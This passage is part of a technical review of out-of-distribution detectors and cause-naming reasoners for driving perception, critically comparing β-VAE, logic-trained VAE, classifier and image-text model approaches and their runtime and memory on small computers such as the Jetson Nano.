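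The 2021 detector had an F1 of 96.98 percent on the familiar scene, the scene with both changes, and the new road. This is close to the highest score possible with its delay in raising alarms, which averaged 12.6 images. A scene that changes after two seconds has 234 OOD images. With no other mistakes, the detector's recall would be 94.6 percent and its precision 100 percent, which gives an F1 of 97.2 percent.

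The score therefore depends heavily on how long the scenes last. If they had ended after five seconds instead of 20, the same detector with the same delay would have had a recall of 68 percent and an F1 of 81 percent. The rise in F1 from 91 percent in 2020 to 97 percent in 2021 may partly reflect longer scenes, so it is not good evidence of a better detector.

About 60 percent of the images across the three scenes were OOD, so a detector that raised an alarm at every image would have a precision of 60 percent, a recall of 100 percent and an F1 of 75 percent. The tested detector is clearly much better than that, but scores in the 70s or 80s on this test are less impressive than they look.

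The window length and the CUSUM settings were the same as in 2020, although the VAE and the selected latent variables had changed. This is encouraging, because settings that worked only because of some peculiarity of the first network would probably have failed on the second. However, both networks processed images from the same simulator.

### Reading the figures with the formulas swapped

The other main result is a minimum sensitivity of 96 percent, the lower of the detector's scores in the heavy-rain scene and the bright scene. The team measured sensitivity as recall, but the paper swaps the formulas for precision and recall, so the figure is ambiguous. The detector caught at least 96 percent of the OOD images in each scene if the team followed the paper's definition of recall in words, or at least 96 percent of its alarms were justified if they used the printed formula. The journal version,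 which Ramakrishna and colleagues published in April 2022, has the same error.

The definition of sensitivity in words, as recall, is probably the right one. Each of the two scenes has only 26 familiar images, so a detector can raise at most 26 false alarms per scene. Another network in the study had a minimum sensitivity of 35 percent. If this figure were precision, the network could have raised at most 14 correct alarms for 234 OOD images, which is unlikely for a network with an F1 of 81 percent on the other scenes. A recall of 96 percent also roughly agrees with the average delay, which alone would limit recall to about 95 percent.

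### Which design choices mattered?

Ramakrishna and colleagues compared networks whose β and number of latent variables came from different searches, some for the highest mutual information gap (MIG) and others for the lowest VAE loss. They also compared detectors that use five selected latent variables with detectors that use all of them. In the table, "sensitivity" means minimum sensitivity, and a dash means the study has no result.

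| Goal of the search | Search method | Latent variables | β | F1, five selected | Sensitivity, five selected | F1, all | Sensitivity, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest MIG | Bayesian or grid | 30 | 1.4 | 97.0% | 96% | – | – |
| Highest MIG | Random | 40 | 1.5 | 80.8% | 35% | – | – |
| Lowest loss | Bayesian | 30 | 1.0 | 95.8% | 63% | 85.9% | 73% |
| Lowest loss | Grid | 40 | 1.0 | 84.7% | 54% | 69.0% | 42% |
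| Lowest loss | Random | 30 | 1.2 | 94.9% | 71% | 89.7% | 53% |

Selecting five latent variables raised the F1 by 5 to 16 percentage points in all three direct comparisons, which is fairly convincing evidence for the selection step. Its effect on sensitivity was less consistent, since one of the three networks had higher sensitivity with all its latent variables (73 percent) than with five (63 percent). The detector with all 40 latent variables had a lower F1 than a detector that raises an alarm for every image.

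The benefit of a higher β is less clear. One network with β = 1 came within about 1 percentage point of the best F1. Its sensitivity was much lower, at 63 percent against 96 percent, so it probably missed many images in which only rain or only brightness had changed. Every network with 30 latent variables had a higher F1 than both networks with 40, whatever the goal of the search, so the number of latent variables may have mattered more than β or MIG. It is hard to be sure with only five combinations of settings, especially since the study does not report how much the scores vary when a network is retrained with the same settings.

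None of these scores measures whether the reasoners identified the right cause. This is a considerable gap, because MIG was maximised to give rain and brightness separate latent variables. The comparison suggests the chosen settings are good for detecting unfamiliar images, but it does not show whether a higher MIG makes the reasoners more accurate.

### One-class classifiers on the weather scenes

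When only the rain or only the brightness changed, the Deep SVDD and VAE classifiers for the other factor had mostly zero precision and recall. This is desirable for finding the cause, because a brightness classifier should not flag a change when only the rain has changed, but Ramakrishna and colleagues count it as poor detection.

When both conditions changed, a chain of classifiers could identify both, but a single classifier could not. A chain therefore seems able to find the right cause in all three weather scenes, as the β-VAE reasoners did. Only the results on the new road support the claim that the β-VAE is better at identifying causes.

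### The new road

Ramakrishna and colleagues report a precision of roughly 1 percent for the chains on the new road. The score is low almost by definition, because every alarm for rain or brightness there was false. Still, a machine that relied on the chains would respond as if it were raining heavily when the road was dry.

The β-VAE system scored 46 percent at identifying that neither rain nor brightness was responsible. The swapped formulas make this number harder to interpret:

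- As precision, it would mean that both reasoners correctly stayed silent for 46 percent of the images that set off the detector.
- As recall, it would mean that the system gave the correct answer for 46 percent of all the images of the new road.

The two readings differ little if the detector raised an alarm for nearly all of these images, as the plotted run suggests. On either reading, the system failed to rule out rain and brightness more than half the time.

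This is hard to reconcile with the plot, in which both reasoners stay below their thresholds. The plot shows a short segment, while the score comes from 20 runs, so a reasoner may have raised a false alarm later in the scene or in other runs. Ramakrishna and colleagues do not explain the difference. They conclude that the detector "can precisely identify if the features of interest are responsible", which is too strong for a score of 46 percent.

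The score also needs to be considered together with the weather scenes, because two reasoners that never raised an alarm would score perfectly on the new road but be useless in heavy rain. The β-VAE reasoners did respond to rain and brightness, so the absence of alarms in the plotted run is informative.

The new-road scene also differed from the training scenes in cloud cover, with 50 percent cloud compared to apparently 25 percent in all the training scenes. The clouds probably didn't set off the detector, because the heavy-rain scene had 50 percent cloud too and caused no alarm during its first two seconds. Another test on the same road with 25 percent cloud would have been a simple way to make sure.

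### Real street photographs

Sundar and colleagues had already tested β-VAEs on nuScenes in 2020, using a separate network for each factor. Each network evaluated single images, without a martingale. Each test set had 100 images.

| Factor | OOD images | OOD images flagged | Familiar images flagged | Training images above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time of day | Night | 95% | 1% | 25% |
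| Traffic | Heavy traffic | 74% | 10% | 30% |
| Pedestrians | Pedestrians present | 100% | 0% | 8% |

The result for night is the most believable because night changes the whole image. The results for heavy traffic and pedestrians are weaker evidence because the two always appeared together.

The low false-alarm rates are also suspicious. The team set the threshold for time of day so that 25 percent of the training images scored above it, yet only 1 percent of the familiar test images did. The team describes those test images as coming from the same scene, so they were probably much less varied than the training set. On a varied set of daytime streets, the false-alarm rate could well be closer to 25 percent.

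The 2021 study then tried the single-encoder method on nuImages. The training images came from four scenes with both traffic and pedestrians, and an image counted as OOD if it lacked either. The familiar test scene had only 30 images, from a sunny road in Singapore. The detector raised no false alarms there, but the traffic reasoner's score rose for two images, perhaps because a vehicle blended into the background.

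The OOD scene had 70 images from a similar road. The detector flagged 65 of them (93 percent), and the pedestrian reasoner flagged 61. All the misses came at the start of the scene. This is a good result for real photographs, but it comes from 35 seconds of driving in one place.

It is unclear whether the traffic reasoner was right, because the paper contradicts itself. In the scene description, traffic is within the training range for most images, but in the discussion of the results it is mostly zero, which would make it OOD. The reasoner did not flag traffic as OOD for most of the scene, so it was right only if the scene description is correct.

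The test also covered streets with no pedestrians but not unexpected crowds, which are more dangerous for a car to miss. The training images included streets with "more than five" pedestrians, a category with no upper limit, so even a large crowd could not count as OOD.

Ramakrishna and colleagues call these results preliminary and describe several obstacles to using real data:

- The image sequences have gaps in time, especially after the team divides them into training and test sets.
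- The labels are coarse and take a lot of preparation.
- Trees, shadows, reflections and traffic lights take up space in the latent variables. The team thinks that such background details also slowed the reasoners' response.
- Few scenes show one factor changing gradually, which makes it difficult to rank the latent variables.
- Similar scenes that differ in only one factor are hard to find.

A larger dataset would help with the last two obstacles, but not much with the background details.

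### Tests by other researchers

In the artificial-weather tests by Kaur and colleagues, the β-VAE detector had an AUROC of 0.98 for snow and 0.96 for darkness. The VAE reconstruction detector of Cai and Koutsoukos scored 0.53 and 0.51, barely better than guessing. These results are good independent support for using latent variables instead of reconstruction error.

Fog was a serious exception. At a threshold that accepted at least 90 percent of familiar windows, the β-VAE detected 99.7 percent of the snowy windows and 71.9 percent of the dark ones, but only 2.75 percent of the foggy ones. A foggy window usually scored as more familiar than a clear one, which is why the AUROC for fog was below 0.5. Perhaps fog removes so much contrast that the encoder's means move towards zero, which lowers the KL divergence. If so, no threshold would make the detector reliable in fog.

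Kaur and colleagues did not test whether the method can find the cause. Rahiminasab, Yuhas and Easwaran tested this on new CARLA images in *Out of Distribution Reasoning by Weakly-Supervised Disentangled Logic Variational Autoencoder* (2022). The 2021 method selected the same latent variable for both rain and city. Rahiminasab and Easwaran had also worked on the 2021 study, so unfamiliarity with the method probably does not explain the failure.

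Nobody appears to have tested the reasoners in a car on a real road. Some physical tests have used small robots, but they tested only detection. In *Embedded out-of-distribution detection on an autonomous robot platform*, a robot stopped before hitting an obstacle in 35 of 40 runs. The robot in *Compressing VAE-Based Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Embedded Deployment* encountered only changes in brightness, so there was no second factor that a reasoner could have confused with brightness.

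## How else can a detector be made to name the cause?

Ramakrishna and colleagues trained their VAE on images without factor labels, then looked for the latent variables that encoded rain and brightness. That search can succeed only if training happens to put rain and brightness in different latent variables. Engineers can instead choose before training which latent variable will represent rain. They can also skip latent variables and use a classifier or an image-text model, which outputs the name of a condition directly.

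### Why unlabelled images are not enough

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that no method is guaranteed to separate the factors using images alone. The proof constructs a second set of factors that explains the images equally well but mixes the original ones.

Suppose that rain r and brightness b vary independently, and that each follows a standard normal distribution. Now define

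u = (r + b)/√2 and v = (r − b)/√2.

A plot of r against b is a round cloud of points. Turning or flipping a round cloud leaves it unchanged, so u and v are also independent and standard normal. Since u and v determine r and b, a decoder can produce exactly the same images from either pair. The images therefore don't show which pair people would call rain and brightness.

Real factors rarely follow a normal distribution, so the proof converts each factor's value to a percentile, and the percentile to the matching value on a normal curve. It then rotates the values and reverses the conversions. This works for two or more independent factors, and infinitely many rotations are suitable.

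The table shows what u and v would be for three street scenes.

| Scene | r | b | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | 3 | 0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Strong brightness | 0 | 3 | 2.1 | −2.1 |
| Both | 3 | 3 | 4.2 | 0 |

If an encoder had learned u and v, Ramakrishna and colleagues' reasoners could not tell heavy rain from strong brightness. Their KL scores ignore the sign of the mean, so both scenes would get the same two scores. The 2021 procedure picks single latent variables, and neither u nor v alone is a usable rain variable, although an engineer with labelled images could find that (u + v)/√2 gives the rain level.

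The theorem doesn't prove that the procedure must fail. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the theorem covers arbitrary data and doesn't account for any structure that real images may have. Training may also favour one solution over another. Burgess and colleagues make an assumption of this kind when they suggest that a β-VAE separates factors because they need different precision. This may hold for some street scenes and not for others, so it needs to be checked.

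Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of simple images, using six methods and 50 random starts for each setting. On average, the choice of method explained 37 percent of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 percent, and the rest came from the random start. A search that trains only one network for each β can therefore select a value that scored well because of its random start.

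Good settings also transferred poorly between datasets. Even with the same measure of disentanglement, settings chosen on one dataset did at least as well as randomly chosen settings on another in only 59.3 percent of trials. This result gives little reason to reuse β = 1.4 and 30 latent variables on a new robot without testing them.

### What pairs of images add

Labels for every image would give the training process the missing information, but they are expensive. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) studies cheaper kinds of supervision. One is match pairing, which uses pairs of images labelled with the factors they share. For example, a pair can be labelled as having the same amount of rain without anyone measuring that amount.

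They split disentanglement into two properties. Suppose a decoder draws street scenes and its third latent variable is meant to represent rain.

- Consistency means that the rain stays the same as long as the third latent variable does, whatever happens to the others.
- Restrictiveness means that changing only the third latent variable changes only the rain.

Neither property implies the other. If the third latent variable controls both rain and brightness, it can be consistent with rain but is not restricted to it. If two latent variables each affect only rain, both are restricted to rain but neither is consistent with it.

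Shu and colleagues proved that supervising some factors doesn't always separate them from the rest, and gave rules for finding which combinations of supervision do. For example, consistency for each factor is enough for full disentanglement. The guarantees assume that the model reproduces the distribution of the supervised data exactly and that every factor can be recovered from the image. A real network trained on a few thousand street scenes won't meet the first condition, and a single photograph may not show exactly how hard it is raining.

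### Two rules for rain and town

Rahiminasab and colleagues used groups of images to train a VAE with 30 latent variables for CARLA. Before training, they assigned latent variable 3 to rain and latent variable 6 to the town. Retraining the network doesn't change these assignments, so nobody has to search for the right variables again.

The training images formed four groups of 750: low rain in town 3, moderate rain in town 3, low rain in town 4 and moderate rain in town 4. Town 3 has rural roads and town 4 has highways. Two rules apply to each factor:

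- The adaptation rule for rain takes one image with low rain and one with moderate rain from the same town. The encoder must give them different distributions in latent variable 3.
- The isolation rule for rain takes the same pair and requires the distributions in the other 29 latent variables to stay the same.

The pairs for the town variable have the same rain level but come from different towns. Within each pair, latent variable 6 must change, and the other 29, including the rain variable, must not. An encoder that did not respond to rain at all could still satisfy isolation, so the method also needs adaptation.

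The difference between two images in one latent variable is again a KL divergence, but here it compares the two images' distributions with each other instead of with the standard normal:

KL = ½ [ln(σ₂²/σ₁²) + (σ₁² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²)/σ₂² − 1].

If both variances are 0.1, means of 0 and 1 give a KL of 5, and equal means give 0.

The rules use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1. Training first rescales the KL values to this range. The fuzzy version of "for all pairs" is then

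1 − √(average of (1 − a)²),

where a is the rescaled difference for each pair. Differences of 0.8 and 0.6 in the rain variable give about 0.68, so the adaptation loss is 1 − 0.68 = 0.32. If both differences were only 0.1, the loss would be 0.9. The network can therefore satisfy a rule to some degree, which is useful because perfect separation is unlikely in complex scenes. (The traffic-sign rules of Kirchheim and colleagues check a network's answers while it runs, but these rules only affect training.)

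The total loss is the average of six terms: the reconstruction error, the usual KL penalty, and the adaptation and isolation losses for rain and for the town.

One formula, as printed, seems to undermine the rules because it combines the losses from the two towns with a fuzzy "and", which multiplies them. If the rain variable has a loss of 0.1 in town 3 and 0.9 in town 4, the product is 0.09, so the network gets a low loss even though the rule fails in town 4. Adding the losses would avoid this.

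The pairs are also less well matched than the theory requires. Two images from the same town can differ in traffic, buildings and position along the road, because the groups fix only the rain and the town. The isolation rule then penalizes encoding these differences in the other latent variables, even though doing so lowers the reconstruction error.

### How well the logic-trained VAE did

After training, Rahiminasab and colleagues used another 600 images to find two clusters of values in each reasoner's latent variable. For rain, the clusters correspond to the low and moderate levels. They fitted a Gaussian mixture to the clusters, and the reasoner flags an image that is improbable under this mixture. It judges each image separately, without a martingale.

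The test added two unfamiliar rain levels, none and heavy, and an unfamiliar town, town 5, which has urban roads. The rain reasoner had an AUROC of 0.98 and the town reasoner had 0.89. The 2021 method scored 0.7 on rain and 0.25 on town. Two other methods that learn from pairs of images scored about 0.5 on both factors, which is no better than guessing.

The table shows the two latent variables with the most information about each factor in the training images.

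| Method | Factor | Most informative | Second most informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-trained VAE | Rain | L3 (0.36) | L21 (0.01) |
| Logic-trained VAE | Town | L6 (0.69) | L3 (0.02) |
| 2021 method | Rain | L125 (0.28) | L49 (0.28) |
| 2021 method | Town | L49 (0.16) | L125 (0.15) |

The rules clearly worked as intended. With two equally common towns, a latent variable can have at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of information about the town. L6 reaches this maximum, so it identifies the training town almost perfectly. L3 has only about half of the available information about rain, but hardly any other latent variable has more than a trace.

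The 2021 method chose L125 as the reasoner for both factors. Choosing L49 for the town would not have helped much, because L49 also has more information about rain than about the town. Rain and town were mixed across the same two latent variables, much like u and v in the example above.

However, high mutual information does not guarantee good detection. Another pair-based method also had a latent variable with 0.69 nats of information about the town, but its AUROC for the unfamiliar town was about 0.5. A variable can separate two known towns without distinguishing a third from them. The adaptation rule pushes rural roads and highways apart, but nothing in it keeps urban roads away from both clusters. The logic-trained VAE separated one new town from the known ones, but it might not do so for others.

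The rain test was also fairly easy. Each rain level covered a narrow band, with wide gaps between the bands, so no test image was just outside the training range. A useful rain reasoner for a car would have to work close to the edge of that range.

Rahiminasab and colleagues describe the rain test set inconsistently. They state that half of its 2,592 images were OOD, but only 972 had an unfamiliar rain level (none or heavy). The OOD images make up half the set only if they also include 324 images from town 5 with familiar rain. In that case, the high AUROC would be partly due to the rain reasoner reacting to a new town, which it should ignore. The plots group the images by rain level, so the labels were probably right and the statement that half were OOD was probably wrong.

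The designers of the new method ran the comparison themselves. They retuned the 2021 method for these images, which produced a very different network from the original, with β = 3.13 and 152 latent variables. The 0.25 for the town is so far below chance that the new town must usually have looked more familiar than the old ones. An independent repeat on new towns would be valuable, as would a test on real photographs.

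Real data would be harder to prepare, because the number of groups doubles with every extra two-valued factor and many combinations hardly occur on real roads. In *Disentangled and Distilled Encoder for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning with Rademacher Guarantees*, Rahiminasab, Yuhas and Easwaran (2025) still compared groups but compressed the encoder for small computers.

### Classifiers for a fixed list of conditions

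If engineers can collect examples of heavy rain, fog and glare, the simplest reasoner is an ordinary classifier trained to tell them apart. It doesn't require disentanglement, but it must be trained on examples of the unfamiliar conditions, which one-class methods and VAEs are designed to work without.

*VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) built such a classifier for a simulated robot arm. The arm's control network, OpenVLA, turns a camera image and a written instruction into movements. The classifier uses 8,192 numbers that OpenVLA has already computed from the first image and the instruction. A logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of classifier, detects whether the input is OOD, and another assigns it to one of seven types: background, camera, language, light, noise, layout or robot.

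Zhu and colleagues collected 500 familiar and 1,400 OOD inputs across ten tasks, and always tested on a task left out of training. The second classifier named the right type for 91 percent of the OOD inputs, compared with about 14 percent for guessing. Its accuracy was still 88 percent when it used the image without the instruction.

| Type of change | Detected as OOD | Type named correctly |
|---|---|---|
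| Camera | 100% | 97% |
| Robot | 93.5% | 87.5% |
| Background | 91% | 94.5% |
| Noise | 89% | 90% |
| Language | 85% | 100% |
| Light | 72.5% | 83.5% |
| Layout | 61% | 84.5% |

The second column of percentages covers all OOD inputs, including those the first classifier missed. In use, the system would name a cause only for the 1,184 inputs it detected. Light, the type closest to the brightness changes in the driving experiments, was among the hardest to detect and to name.

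The extra computation added about 2 milliseconds to the 179 that OpenVLA needed on a powerful desktop graphics processor. A car whose perception network already computes suitable features could probably add a weather classifier with similarly little extra computation. However, this system classifies only the first image of each task, so it would not identify rain that started halfway through a drive.

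Naming a condition is also different from explaining an error. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) tried to connect conditions to errors with readable rules. They ran an object detector on street photographs from BDD100K and recorded those in which it missed objects. A learning algorithm then grouped the photographs by weather, type of road, time of day and measures of image quality such as brightness and contrast.

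It found ten groups, two of which predicted missed objects. The typical scene in one was a very dark city street on a clear night, and in the other a city street on an overcast day. An engineer can read such a rule and decide where the car should not drive. But people had labelled the weather, road type and time of day in advance, so a car would need classifiers to supply those labels.

The rules were weak as an alarm. On validation images outside the two bad groups, the object detector missed something in about 41 percent of photographs, and the rules flagged only about 4 percent of those. A random alarm caught far more of them but also raised many more false alarms. About 55 percent of the alarms from the rules were justified, compared with 46 percent for the random alarm. The abstract claims that the rules increase safety more than other monitors do, which doesn't fit these results. The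 rules are more useful for planning where to drive than for warning during a drive.

### Asking an image-text model

An image-text model learns from pictures paired with text and can answer questions about a new picture. Engineers can add a condition by writing a new question, without collecting images or retraining anything.

In *ContextVLM*, Sural, Naren and Rajkumar (2024) tested two models on 1,467 images that people had labelled. Each model answered 24 yes-or-no questions about each image, such as whether it was raining or whether the car was in a tunnel. ViLT, with 87 million parameters, answered 93 percent of the questions correctly, and LLaVA, with 13 billion, answered 91 percent correctly. Only about a quarter of the labels were "yes", so answering "no" every time would have scored about 74 percent.

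ViLT was less accurate in difficult weather. In night scenes with rain or snow, it was right about rain in 69 percent of images and about snow in 76 percent. It also reported rain in about a quarter of snowy daytime images. Its "yes" answers in these cases still had an average confidence above 90 percent, so the confidence was of little use for spotting mistakes.

Training on a few dozen labelled examples improved the results, with a final accuracy above 95 percent. But some of this evidence comes from images labelled by image-text models, and labels were kept only if all the models agreed with high confidence. This probably leaves out many of the hardest cases.

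ViLT took 10.5 milliseconds per question on the graphics processor in the researchers' car. At that speed it could answer four or five questions between two camera images, and all 24 in a quarter of a second. LLaVA took at least 27 seconds to answer the full list on a laptop graphics processor, which is too slow to track even changes in the weather.

Later work used larger models and far longer lists of conditions. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 232 conditions, including road markings, signs, damaged surfaces and 12 kinds of weather, with ten images of each. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the labelled condition in 73 percent of images, GPT-4o in 72 percent, Llama 4 Maverick in 67 percent and Molmo-72B in 45 percent. For weather alone, the rates ranged from 32 percent for Molmo to 77 percent for Maverick.

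The wording of the request affected the results. Given a plain list of all the conditions, GPT-4o found 40 percent. The best version used five requests, one for each group of conditions, with definitions and step-by-step instructions, and raised this to 73 percent. Asking the model to check its first answer lowered the result to 36 percent. Asking it to start by identifying the type of road lowered the result to 22 percent, probably because a mistake about the road ruled out the right answer.

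The best version used more than 24,000 tokens (pieces of words) of instructions per image and sent the image five times. Ünal and colleagues consider the accuracy too low for a car to rely on these models alone, but suggest using them to check routes in advance. All four models are from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

These percentages do not account for false alarms. Each image has only one label, although it may show several conditions, so extra answers are not penalized. A model that listed all 232 conditions every time would score 100 percent. In a separate test on roads, buildings, signs and other fixed objects, 18 percent of GPT-4o's detections and 29 percent of Gemini's were wrong.

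A more basic problem is that an image-text model identifies what is in the picture, which may not be what is out of distribution for the perception network. For the steering network in the running example, rain at 40 percent was in distribution and rain at 60 percent was not, but the answer to "Is it raining?" is the same for both. Ünal and colleagues defined light, moderate and heavy precipitation in their instructions, which helps, but the boundary of a training set may fall within one of these categories. A latent variable trained on the same images as the perception network might reflect that boundary.

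Some driving models produce a written explanation along with their planned path, so they could in principle name the cause, but *Lost in Fog* (2026) gives a reason not to rely on this. It degraded camera images and raised an alarm when the explanation differed too much from the one for the clean image. With mild noise, the alarm caught 79 percent of unsafe events and went off falsely on 4 percent of safe ones. With severe noise, it caught 63 percent, and the false alarm rate rose to 27 percent. The explanations stayed fluent but no longer mentioned anything relevant to safety, while the planned path failed. The alarm also needs a clean copy of each image, which a car on the road doesn't have.

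### A condition that nobody listed

If a car drove into smoke from a grass fire and smoke was not on any list of causes, the methods would probably respond in different ways.

| Method | What engineers must list | Likely response to smoke |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 detector and reasoners | Factors | General alarm, with no cause named |
| Logic-trained VAE | Factors | No alarm |
| Condition classifier | Conditions, with examples | The name of a listed condition, such as fog |
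| Image-text model with fixed questions | Questions | "No" to every question, or "yes" to fog |
| Image-text model with an open question | Nothing | Possibly "smoke" |

The first response is the most honest, and the 2021 system can give it because it has a detector as well as reasoners. But the detector would miss smoke that affected only latent variables it does not use, and the reasoners might raise false alarms, as they did on the new road.

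The logic-trained VAE has reasoners but no general detector. Its isolation rules keep changes of town from affecting the rain variable, because the training pairs included such changes. The pairs included no smoke, so smoke could move the rain variable and cause a false report of rain. If smoke moved only the unassigned latent variables, no reasoner would detect it. An engineer could add a general detector that also uses the unassigned variables.

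A classifier like the one in VLA-Scope always picks one of its seven types of change. Reporting "unknown" when no type has a high probability would not always fix this, because softmax confidence can be high even for inputs unlike any training example. The classifier that decides whether an input is OOD has a similar weakness, because it learned from the same seven types. Zhu and colleagues held out a whole task in each round of testing, but never a whole type of change. Training on six types and testing on the seventh would show how the system handles a type it hasn't seen.

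Image-text models have an advantage in naming causes because their vocabulary already includes smoke, floods and fallen trees. But Sural and colleagues asked fixed questions, and Ünal and colleagues required answers from a fixed list, so their accuracy figures are weak evidence of how well the models answer open questions. Open questions also have no natural limit on their answers, because almost every street contains something unusual and the image-text model has no record of the perception network's training data.

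Engineers could combine the approaches by running a small general detector on every image and sending an open question to a larger model only after an alarm. The larger model's delay of several seconds would matter less if the car had already started to respond. Its answer would still be a guess at the cause, because it might name smoke that is visible in the image when something else set off the alarm. In a simulator, engineers could test the guess by removing the smoke and checking whether the alarm stops.

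## Can the detector run in time on a small computer?

A small detector that checks every camera image must finish each check before the next image arrives, while sharing a computer with the perception network. Several published detectors are fast enough on average, but most of the tests used either a faster computer than a small robot has or a small computer that was running nothing else.

### What happens when the detector falls behind

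Images arrive every 50 to 100 milliseconds, and the detector's response time, measured from an image's arrival to the output for it, must not exceed that interval. The Jetson Nano, a small NVIDIA computer used in several of these studies, has four processor cores and one graphics processor (GPU). The version on the test robots has 2 gigabytes of memory in total.

Suppose a detector takes 400 milliseconds per image and the camera delivers 13 images a second. If the detector processes the images in order, after ten seconds it has finished 25 of 130 and is working on an image taken eight seconds earlier. If it always skips to the newest image, it stays up to date but checks only 2.5 images a second. An alarm that needs 13 unfamiliar images then takes 5.2 seconds to go off instead of one, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 72 metres in those 5.2 seconds.

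Ramakrishna and colleagues measured the 400-millisecond time when their detector used all 30 latent variables. Using only the five selected variables reduced it to 74 milliseconds.

### The 2021 detector against its deadline

| Detector | Time per image | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE detector | 74.1 ms | 2.49 GB |
| β-VAE reasoners | about 9 ms | 0.23 GB |
| Deep SVDD, one classifier | 41 ms | 3.2 GB |
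| Deep SVDD, chain of two | 43.4 ms | 6.4 GB |
| VAE reconstruction, one classifier | 53 ms | 3.6 GB |
| VAE reconstruction, chain of two | 57 ms | 7.2 GB |

At 13 images a second, a new image arrives every 77 milliseconds, so the β-VAE detector meets its deadline with less than 3 milliseconds to spare. It uses the least memory of the three types but is the slowest.

These times come from a desktop computer. Ramakrishna and colleagues restricted the programs to one processor core to imitate a Jetson TX2, which is more powerful than the Nano. But that core still ran at desktop speed, so the detector would probably miss its deadline on the real board.

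The comparison with the chains is also unclear, because the test settings allowed classifiers to run on separate cores. Two Deep SVDD classifiers that take 41 milliseconds each should take about 82 on a single core, but the chain took 43, so they probably ran at the same time. On a single core, the chain might well be slower than the β-VAE detector.

The detector also took longer than its calculations should need. Going from five latent variables to 30 added about 300 milliseconds, or 12 for each extra variable. But the encoder always computes all 30, and the KL formula for one variable needs only a handful of arithmetic operations, which should take far less than a millisecond, so something in the program was probably very slow. If each of the five selected variables also took 12 milliseconds, together they account for about 60 of the detector's 74 milliseconds, leaving about 14 for the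 encoder and everything else. A more efficient program could then make the β-VAE detector the fastest of the three, and choosing only five latent variables would save hardly any time.

### Why the memory figures range from 12 megabytes to 2.49 gigabytes

A detector that occupies 2.49 gigabytes would not fit on a Jetson Nano with 2 gigabytes of memory. Rahiminasab and colleagues report 12.4 megabytes for the encoder of their logic-trained VAE. That is about 200 times less, mostly because the two teams counted different things.

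The 12.4 megabytes are the network's stored numbers, about 3.1 million of them at four bytes each, and most are weights. The 2.49 gigabytes, measured with the software library psutil, are all the memory the running program occupied, including the Python interpreter, the machine-learning libraries and all temporary data. A network built to the 2021 design for *Compressing VAE-Based Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Embedded Deployment* has about 17 million weights, which take up 67 megabytes. If the original was about that size, its weights were less than 3 percent of the memory reported.

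The engineer needs to know how much memory the detector uses at its peak, which neither number measures, though both are correct. Besides the weights, the computer has to hold the image and the activations, which are the intermediate results that one layer passes to the next. *What changes after deployment?* (2026), a survey of learning on very small devices, treats peak memory as the limit that decides whether a program can run at all, and adds that the system software also uses some of the memory.

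The projected 136.8 gigabytes for a chain of 38 VAE classifiers is exactly 38 times the 3.6 gigabytes of one classifier's program, so it counts the interpreter and libraries 38 times, although a single program could load them once. At 67 megabytes each, the weights of 38 networks would need about 2.6 gigabytes, which is still too much for a Jetson Nano. The projection of 10.96 gigabytes for the β-VAE is probably too high for the same reason.

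### Smaller images

In *Design Methodology for Deep Out-of-Distribution Detectors in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems*, Yuhas, Ng and Easwaran (2022) tried to save time by giving a β-VAE detector simpler images. They used two small robots that drove around a model town, one with a Jetson Nano and the other with a Raspberry Pi 4 and a Coral, a USB accelerator for neural networks. They digitally added rain to some images and changed the brightness of others.

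A genetic algorithm selected the image size, the resizing method, and colour or greyscale. It started with random combinations of these settings, tested them, and built new combinations from the best ones, with occasional random changes. It tested five combinations in each of 16 rounds. Separate searches covered small, medium and large images, so that the faster small images weren't eliminated for being less accurate than the large ones.

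Each combination's score was the harmonic mean of its AUROC for brightness and its AUROC for rain, which is lower than the ordinary average when a detector is good at only one. With 26-pixel colour images, for example, the AUROC was 0.823 for brightness but 0.5 for rain, no better than guessing. The harmonic mean is 0.62, compared with an ordinary average of 0.66.

| Image | Score with 32-bit numbers | Score with 8-bit numbers |
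|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels wide, colour (original) | 0.831 | 0.836 |
| 212 pixels, greyscale | 0.837 | 0.836 |
| 86 pixels, greyscale | 0.813 | 0.834 |
| 29 pixels, greyscale | 0.802 | 0.817 |

Image size can't be the only reason the 26-pixel detector missed rain, though shrinking an image would plausibly erase thin raindrops and preserve overall brightness. The 29-pixel detector scored 0.802, which is possible only if its AUROC was at least 0.67 for both conditions. Results also varied between detectors with the same image size but different resizing methods, so an engineer should test each factor separately after every change.

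The main result was that response time fell by 37.5 percent and AUROC fell by 3.5 percent. The drop in AUROC matches that of the 29-pixel version at 32 bits, which scored 96.5 percent of the original's AUROC. I find the time saving surprisingly small, because the original colour image contains 150,528 numbers, 179 times as many as the 841 in a 29-pixel greyscale image. Most of the remaining time must go to work that doesn't shrink with the image.

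### Smaller numbers

The 8-bit scores in the table come from quantisation, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits. A common scheme represents a real number r by an integer q between 0 and 255:

r ≈ S × (q − Z),

where S is a scale and Z is the integer that stands for zero. With S = 0.01 and Z = 100, a weight of 0.237 becomes 124, which stands for 0.24. The weight takes one byte instead of four, and many small processors handle integers faster than fractional numbers.

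Quantisation did not reduce accuracy here and seemed to improve it for the smaller images. Yuhas and colleagues suggest that computing a new calibration set for the 8-bit networks may explain part of this. Gains of one or two hundredths could also be due to chance.

On the Jetson's GPU, using 16-bit numbers was usually slower than using 32-bit ones, probably because converting between them took time. For small images, running the 8-bit network on the CPU was faster than using the GPU. Splitting the detector into several programs that could run in parallel made it slower, and the team suspects that the Jetson ran out of memory and had to move data to and from much slower storage.

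### An activation function that the chip could not compute

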